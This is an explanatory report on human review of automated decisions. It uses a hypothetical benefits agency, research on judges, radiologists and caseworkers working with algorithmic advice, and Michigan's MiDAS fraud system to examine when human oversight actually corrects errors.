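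To reduce the work of review, an agency can send reviewers only the cases where the system's output is uncertain, or that meet some other criterion. One technique is conformal prediction, in which the model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that, for certain tasks, people decide more accurately when they can choose only from that set. However, the guarantee holds only on average. Since 98% of the agency's claims are honest, a model that labeled every claim regular would be right 98% of the time but miss every dishonest claim.

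The agency can calculate how uncertain a prediction must be for a check to be worthwhile. A wrong refusal costs €600, a missed irregular claim costs €760, and a check that always finds the truth costs €20. Checking is therefore cheaper than refusing a claim unchecked unless the claim is more than about 97% likely to be irregular, and cheaper than paying it unchecked unless that likelihood is below about 3%. This means nearly every flagged claim counts as "uncertain" for this agency.

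Selecting cases by uncertainty also misses those where the model is confidently wrong. The claimant with the late-filing employer scored 81, well above the threshold, because nothing in the data distinguished a late filing from hidden income. Adding rules based on the facts of a claim makes sense, such as sending a reviewer any claim where the only problem is a one-month income gap.

When there are too many decisions to review, an organisation may check a sample afterwards. The EDPS points out that this can come too late to prevent harm, and that people outside the sample may have no remedy. Sampling can reveal faults in the system, but it can't replace review of the decisions it leaves out.

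Review on request happens after the decision, if the person affected asks for it. It suits small errors that people can easily notice and the organisation can quickly reverse, such as a wrong appointment time. It is a poor main safeguard for benefit refusals. If the agency refused all flagged claims automatically and a quarter of the honest claimants asked for a review, the other 7,350 would go without money they were owed. At €600 each, they would lose €4.4 million, while reviewing every flagged claim before deciding costs €228,000. The agency still needs review on request as a backup, because reviewers make mistakes too. Someone other than the first reviewer should handle it.

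### Four conditions and one badly designed job

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
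- **Self-control:** they can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Suppose the agency's reviewer sees a screen with the claim form, the tax record and a score of 81 in red. One button confirms the refusal, and another refers the file to a supervisor, for which the reviewer must write a justification. The reviewer has no way to contact the claimant or the employer. The target is 90 files a day, or five minutes each, and the team gets a bonus for the irregular claims it finds.

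This job fails all four conditions. The reviewer can't pay a claim, so causal power is weak. The file contains the same two income figures that led to the model's error, so the reviewer can't find out which is right. Hardly anyone can concentrate on 90 similar files a day, which is a problem of self-control. The bonus rewards refusals, so it works against fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility. If that is right, this reviewer is not fully responsible for the wrong refusals, and most of the blame belongs to the managers who designed the job. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because that depends on the context. The conditions are useful for finding faults in a job description, but can't show that a well-designed job produces good decisions.

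### Power to change the outcome

The agency should start by changing the buttons on the reviewer's screen so that the reviewer can pay the claim, refuse it, ask for more information and correct a wrong record. If the reviewer can't correct the record, the same mistake may cause the claimant to be flagged again. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends stating the power to override in the task description and making the override command easy to reach on the screen.

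Formal authority isn't enough if nobody has shown staff how to use it. The consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever told them how to change anything in the system.

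The EDPS also wants operators to be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, which would give individual reviewers some systemic control. For the benefits agency, a reasonable version would let any reviewer freeze all pending refusals for a day while the model's owner investigates. A false alarm would do the agency little harm because it would delay those refusals by only a day.

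### The facts and the system's grounds

A reviewer who has only the model's inputs can check little more than its arithmetic. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore suggests asking whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm. An algorithm may treat a huge amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. It may also draw the wrong conclusion from a blank address field when the person's address is protected. At the benefits agency, reviewers can usually find the missing facts in a payslip or by phoning the employer.

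The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override decisions, and monitoring that includes override rates. The guidance is a practical aid, but EU data protection law can treat a decision as fully automated if human involvement is only token.

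Reviewers also need to know why the system flagged a claim. The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores and plain-language reasons. The Dutch draft is warier of scores, because a number such as 0.5 means little without context and a score shown in red can suggest guilt. To address both concerns, the agency could replace a red 81 with "March income on the claim does not match the tax record" and "about one flagged claim in seven is irregular". The reviewer would then know what to check and that most flagged claimants are honest.

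### Judging before seeing the score

People tend to stick close to the first figure they see, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending and then pays more attention to facts that fit it. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's output. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks and notes that some radiology departments encourage doctors to do this.

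Reviewers who see only flagged claims know that the model rated each one suspicious, even if the score is hidden. The Dutch draft suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select, as UWV already does. Reviewing 1,000 extra claims at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours of staff time.

A workable sequence at the agency would be:

1. The reviewer opens a file, which may or may not be flagged, and sees the claim, the tax record and any payslips.
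2. The reviewer records a provisional decision and the main reason for it.
3. The screen then shows whether the model flagged the claim, and why.
4. The reviewer makes a final decision, and the agency stores both decisions.

The stored decisions show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the model's output. If the agency later establishes the truth about a sample of these claims, it can learn whether the changes improved the decisions. But a reviewer working without the model's reasons may overlook the March discrepancy and spend longer on the file. The agency could try the sequence on a few hundred claims before requiring it for all of them.

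### Competence

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens offers a good test of a reviewer's competence, which is whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. Reviewers at the benefits agency need to know the benefit rules and how payroll reporting works. They also need to understand in general terms how the model reaches its results, which inputs matter most and how often it is wrong. If one person can't reasonably know both the subject and the system, as may happen in medicine, the authority suggests a team with both kinds of expertise.

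Training should include real mistakes the system has made. The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. The agency could give new reviewers 20 closed files, including late filings, duplicate employers and tax records matched to the wrong person, and ask them to work out what happened. The EDPS checklist adds that operators should periodically make decisions without the system, which would show whether their own skills are fading.

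### Time and staffing

If each flag takes 30 minutes to review, threshold A requires 5,700 hours of review and costs €228,000. That is about 3.6 full-time reviewers, if each works 1,600 hours a year. At five minutes per flag, it requires 950 hours, or 0.6 of a full-time reviewer, and costs €38,000.

If hurried reviewers wrongly refuse just 317 more honest claimants, about 3% of the 9,800, those claimants' losses cancel out the €190,000 saving. Five minutes may not even be enough to reach an employer by phone. If the agency can fund only 950 hours, it would do better to review 1,900 claims properly and pay the rest than to rush through all 11,400. If it can fund 1,480 hours, slightly less than one full-time post, it could move to threshold B and review all 2,960 flagged claims properly.

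If the average is 30 minutes per file, some files will still need much less time and others much more. A typing error may take two minutes to clear up, while the file of a claimant with five employers could take all morning. So the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no ideal time, but it warns against daily minimums. As an extreme example, it cites research on moderators for a large social network who typically had only a few seconds for each post.

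The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and rotation between tasks so that reviewers don't decide out of habit. If the agency capped reviewers at 14 files a day, it would need about four staff instead of 3.6. The cap would leave reviewers some time for long phone calls and breaks.

For serious decisions, the EDPS also recommends that more than one person check independently. Having two reviewers examine every flag would double the 5,700 hours. Sending only proposed refusals to a second reviewer would take much less time. If the first reviewers upheld 2,400 flags, this would add 1,200 hours, or three quarters of a post. The second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion before reaching their own, since it could anchor them just as a score does.

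### Protection from penalties

Polish job centres show how an organisation can let staff override an algorithm and then discourage them from doing so. Between 2014 and 2019 the centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which affected how much support people received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that, according to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned advisers not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

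Both authorities recommend recording overrides, so the recording itself was not the mistake. The Polish advisers were discouraged because apparently only overrides would attract scrutiny, not decisions to accept the algorithm's category. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may also leave an output alone even when they disagree with it. At threshold A, 86% of flags are wrong. If each override required a ten-minute form, reviewers who caught every wrong flag would spend about 1,630 hours a year, the equivalent of a full-time job, explaining correct decisions. The agency should ask for the same short reason whether a reviewer confirms a flag or overrides it.

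A sensible rule is that a reviewer who looked at the evidence and recorded a reason faces no penalty if the override turns out to be wrong. Reviewers' work should still be checked, and confirming flags without reading the files should count as poor work even if most of those flags are correct.

The agency also has to end the bonus for finding irregular claims, because it creates a conflict of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the ranking. The agency could instead reward accuracy on audited files, counting wrong refusals as well as wrong payments.

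### Hearing the claimant

The agency's data doesn't show the late-filing employer's mistake, but the claimant may be able to explain it in one phone call. Hearing the person affected is therefore one of the easiest ways to improve a reviewer's epistemic access. This should happen before the decision, since a refusal could leave the claimant without money for rent.

The claimant can help only if the agency says what the problem is. Under draft Dutch guidelines on explaining automated decisions, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an explanation is a way for people to check their data, give their side, seek human intervention and challenge the decision. A letter saying "your claim has been identified as high risk" doesn't help the claimant do any of these things. A useful letter would give the two March figures, ask for a payslip or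 the employer's number, set a reasonable deadline and include a phone number that someone answers.

Contacting people also has drawbacks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that they may find a request for more information unwelcome, and that further investigation can affect them significantly. Reviewers should first check what the agency already holds, and ask only for information that would settle the question. They should not treat silence as an admission, which is in effect what happened under Robodebt. If a claimant doesn't reply, the reviewer could phone them or contact their employer before deciding.

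### Detecting nominal review

Review is nominal when a person formally approves decisions but hardly examines them. Organisations may not know whether their own review is nominal. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent the Dutch tax service its findings on more than 100 tools the service used to select cases for attention. According to the authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the tax service reported human intervention for more than three quarters of them. The authority told the service to assess whether that intervention was meaningful, which depended on factors such as time pressure, training and whether staff could go against the algorithm.

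The simplest evidence is the time reviewers spend on each case. Averages can mislead, because a reviewer who closes nine files in two minutes each and leaves the tenth open for 4.7 hours averages 30 minutes per file. The agency should look at the median, and at whether reviewers opened the payslips or contacted anyone. Even so, a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

Override rates are also easy to collect but harder to interpret, because the same rate can result from good or poor review. The EDPS reports that an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the algorithm was wrong only in the 5% of cases where officers departed from it, they caught every mistake. If it was wrong in 20% of cases, they missed at least three quarters of its mistakes.

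At the benefits agency, an audit has established that only 14% of flags are correct, so a 5% override rate would show that reviewers were missing most of the wrong flags. Even if every override were right, they would refuse more than 9,200 honest claims. A high rate doesn't prove good work either. A perfect reviewer would override 86% of flags, but so would one who cleared 86% of files at random, refusing about 1,375 honest claims and paying about 1,375 irregular ones. A target for overrides would therefore be a bad idea. The Dutch draft sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for investigation.

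Planted errors test more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airport security uses software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The agency could copy closed claims, change the names, and put them in the queue with flags it knows to be right or wrong. It needs both right and wrong flags, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every wrong one. It must also make sure no planted file leads to a letter or a payment. The EDPS adds that such tests shouldn't harm operators' performance.

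Suppose each reviewer gets 20 planted files with wrong flags and 20 with correct ones. Three hypothetical reviewers might produce these results:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per file | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Override rate on real flags | 4% | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong planted flags overridden | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct planted flags confirmed | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

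Reviewer 1 confirms nearly everything, and Reviewer 2 clears nearly everything. Reviewers 2 and 3 have almost the same override rate, but only Reviewer 3 can tell honest claims from irregular ones.

Twenty files can reveal differences this large, but not smaller ones. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20 wrong flags, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Pooling 80 such files across four reviewers would narrow the range to about 49% to 70%, but that estimate describes the process more than any one reviewer. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones, because reviewers may catch every misplaced comma and still miss late filings. A planted file can test whether reviewers would phone the employer only if someone is there to answer.

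This kind of monitoring can make reviewers afraid to challenge the system, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out. The agency should tell reviewers that it plants files, give them feedback on what they missed, and use the results first to look for faults in the process. If all four reviewers miss the same planted late filing, the cause is more likely to be their training, their workload or the screen they use than individual carelessness.

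## Whether reviewers correct the system's mistakes

The benefits agency can use planted files to test how well its own reviewers catch mistakes, but only after it has hired them. Before that, it has to rely on research about other reviewers. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and found that policies requiring human review rarely cite such research. Green then proposed that institutions justify their systems instead.

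Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise that staff have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines the term precisely. Green argues that all of these policies assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes. The few documents that mention evidence usually warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

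The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin relied on the same assumption when they allowed controversial risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't tell good scores from bad ones, that freedom protects defendants much less than the courts supposed.

Green concluded that the vast majority of research contradicts the assumption. For example, London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged the matches correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. But Green's article came out in 2022, and much of the best evidence is newer.

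### Early experiments

In 2019 Green and Chen tested how people use an algorithm's advice when predicting what criminal defendants will do before trial. Green later wrote that the advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but that people were typically wrong about when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it.

The participants were predicting the future, which is hard for anyone. Radiologists reading a mammogram have the evidence in front of them, but a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions could mislead them too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists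 rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Those figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, made that kind of comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below its baseline.

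The most encouraging early study examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical glitch fed it some wrong inputs, such as a zero for a family's past contact with services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

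Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case in the highest-risk category without an investigation. They still closed 34% of these cases this way, and 43% of those that were in the category only because of the glitch. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those the glitch had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

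In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right data. The results therefore show that staff can catch faulty data. They are much weaker evidence that staff can catch a model's errors when the data is correct, such as those the benefits agency's model makes about late-filing employers.

### Beating the human and beating the system

An agency might want to know whether reviewers decide better with a score than without it, whether their decisions are better than those made by following the score alone, or whether their decisions are fairer. Researchers often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

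Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) separated the first two in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In October 2026 they published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

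Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means the human and AI together did better.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the human alone and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

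AI usually helps people do better, but on average a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The lower right figure is less certain than the others because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone.

Comparing the pair with whichever of the two performs better alone is also a harsh test, because an organisation may not know in advance which that will be, and random error tends to inflate the higher of two measured averages. Where the law or ethics rules out full automation, the relevant comparison may be with the human alone.

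In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the pair fell well short of it (g = −0.54). One research team used the same experimental design, with an equally accurate AI, on different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
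| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, but results vary enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular team of reviewers will perform.

### Judges who override risk scores

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and they are free to ignore it. It is hard to tell whether they are right when they do, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

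Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so their cases help to show how such people behave when released. The researchers used this evidence to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with the same share of defendants released as under each judge.

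The judges' overrides increased misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The differences between them seem to come from how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people.

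A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 cases in which the judge was randomly shown or not shown the algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. But the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

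The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well judges and the algorithm could tell risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as given, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still make many mistakes if somebody sets its threshold for harsh recommendations too low. If that happened in Dane County, the judge was partly compensating for a poor systemic choice. The places, judges and algorithms also differed, so we can't be confident that this is the whole explanation.

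Judges may also follow an algorithm to protect themselves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Reviewing the wider research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

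### Trials with language models

In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

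Later trials were more favourable to physicians working with AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 in a second trial made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether its opinion came before or after theirs. Neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

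The trial closest to the benefits agency's situation involved 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers fixed in advance what share of the suggestions were correct, from 53% to 100%.

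The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) scored 57%, and those with the best (96% to 100%) scored 76%. Even the worst chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers with the best ones would have scored much higher by accepting every suggestion. They got only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion they saw was correct.

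Caseworkers also accepted many wrong suggestions. On easy questions, those who saw a wrong suggestion got about 30% right, while the control group got 75% right on the same questions. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so they trusted it too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right.

A simple formula gives the effect of this on the final decisions. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, r the share of those cases that reviewers also get right, and w the share of the system's mistakes that reviewers correct.

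**Accuracy of reviewer and system together = a × r + (1 − a) × w**

The system alone has an accuracy of a. The pair therefore beats it when a × r + (1 − a) × w > a, which rearranges to a < w / (1 − r + w). Applying this to the radiologists, and to the caseworkers on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, gives:

| Reviewers | Right when the system is right (r) | Right when the system is wrong (w) | The pair beats the system alone if the system's accuracy is below |
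|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |
| Caseworkers | 72.9% | 18.5% | 41% |

On the same 35 questions, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right. A caseworker and chatbot together would beat caseworkers alone if the chatbot's accuracy was above about 36%, but would beat the chatbot alone only if its accuracy was below about 41%. A real chatbot built for such caseworkers got 85% of the study's questions right. The calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way however good the system is. That was roughly true of the caseworkers, whose rate of agreement with the chatbot didn't vary significantly with its quality, but it may not be true of reviewers who get regular feedback.

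The benefits agency's reviewers can improve on the model much more easily, because at threshold A only 14% of the flags they see are correct. Suppose they confirm 90% of the correct flags but overturn only 20% of the wrong ones. Compared with automatic refusal, they would pay 1,960 more honest claimants and 160 more irregular claims. That is clearly better than the model alone, but still a bad result, because they would refuse 7,840 honest claimants.

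If the agency also had reviewers check the 88,600 unflagged claims, the reviewers could easily make more mistakes than they corrected. Only 400 of those claims are irregular. Reviewers who wrongly refused 1% of the honest ones would make 882 new mistakes, more than twice the number they could correct.

### Whether review reduces unfairness

More accurate decisions aren't necessarily fairer. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They call checking an AI's fairness in advance "systemic" oversight and letting people override its decisions "individual" oversight.

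The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do sums and play a game that involved repaying borrowed money. They also trained models to predict how well each person would do. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between pairs of these people as if hiring or lending, 12 times each. Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

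Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a bias against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI didn't reduce their bias by nationality, which came from their own preferences. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

Participants followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its ratings. In interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the project, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion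 for choices based on a short table of facts. Real recruiters can also meet the applicants, which could make them fairer or more biased.

Evidence from courts is mixed. In Kentucky, judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. In the 2023 version of the study, Albright also reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores. The algorithm treated these defendants alike, so the wider gap came from how judges responded to it.

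*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports early results from Dane County suggesting that the scores widened an existing difference between men and women but had no substantial effect on racial differences. Allegheny County's hotline staff investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more White children after the score arrived. In the mid-Atlantic city, the 10% of judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer. Human review can therefore reduce unfairness, but an agency can't assume that it will.

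### Why the results differ

The Allegheny staff had information that the faulty score didn't reflect, because they heard the call and could look up the family's correct records. The best judges also relied on facts that the algorithm lacked. By contrast, the physicians read written cases that the model could also read, and the researchers asked the Los Angeles caseworkers not to look anything up. These differences support letting the benefits agency's reviewers phone employers.

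Reviewers need to be good at the task as well as have extra information. Most of the bail judges had extra information and still made things worse, and the radiologists became less accurate even though they could see the whole image. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support the need for skill, as does the smaller drop in accuracy among experienced radiologists. The Allegheny staff had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. But skill is only partial protection, since wrong suggestions caused many errors even on questions that most caseworkers could answer without help.

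How a system presents its output might also affect whether people notice errors, but evidence that explanations help is inconsistent. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, though other features of those experiments could be the cause. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

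The Allegheny score came with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of its inputs might have helped staff discover the glitch, or might have discouraged them from checking the original records. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text is even more persuasive than a list, but notes that the studies it covers didn't test this directly. In one chatbot experiment, community health workers followed 85% of correct answers in clear-cut cases, but also 59% of incorrect ones (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2025).

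Workload probably matters too, but there is less evidence for it. Older studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues link time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent a median of about 38 seconds on each question, with or without a chatbot, and 37% failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main results because real caseworkers also have many demands on their attention.

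Short experiments can also miss how habits change. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use a chatbot less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. None of the trials described here randomly varied how many cases people had to review. The benefits agency could do this itself by randomly assigning some reviewers 14 files a day and others 30, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches over several months.

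## Which errors each kind of control can correct

Experiments with reviewers measure how well people judge the cases they are shown. The amount of harm a kind of control can prevent also depends on its reach, meaning which errors it gives people a chance to correct.

Individual control can correct mistakes about one person. A reviewer can learn that an employer filed late, or that a tax record belongs to a stranger with the same name. The designers of the benefits agency's model could not have listed all such accidents in advance. But reviewers see only the claims that the model flags. At threshold A, 400 irregular claims go unflagged, so no reviewer opens them.

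Systemic control reaches every case, including those nobody complains about. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the county assessor had long valued cheaper homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. In 2021 the assessor introduced a machine-learning model with better location data in Chicago. The average error in the city's valuations fell from 40% to 28%, and about half of the relative over-valuation of cheaper homes disappeared, though this last estimate is imprecise because Liu could compare only three areas. Only about 13% of the county's homes have an appeal in a given year, so appeals could hardly have achieved this.

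The same reach also spreads mistakes across many cases. When the model was first used in the county's southern suburbs in 2023, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled in five years and had just stopped rising. The model valued homes at roughly the level prices had reached, so its values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest. The error did not come from a wrong fact about any one house, so an assessor checking a single file might not have noticed it.

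### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS flagged people who had received benefits in a quarter when an employer also reported paying them. If the employer hadn't listed pay by week, MiDAS spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income.
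2. It sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. People who had chosen paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. Others got a letter, sometimes at an address from which earlier mail had come back.
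3. If nobody replied within 10 days online or 14 by post, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if the person chose "I needed the money", or said that somebody else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied any intent.
4. The state demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. If the person neither appealed nor paid, it could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

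Under Michigan law, fraud had to be intentional, and MiDAS had no way to establish intent. The agency's staff had been reluctant to find people guilty of fraud because they considered the penalty too harsh. A contractor recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture". The software therefore replaced individual judgment where it was most needed, in deciding whether a person had intended to commit fraud.

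The agency later re-examined every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the last column follows:

| Original decision | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
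| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) states that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That number may be close, but the official figures don't establish it, because they count cases and one person could have several. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the software's error was often to treat a real overpayment as fraud.

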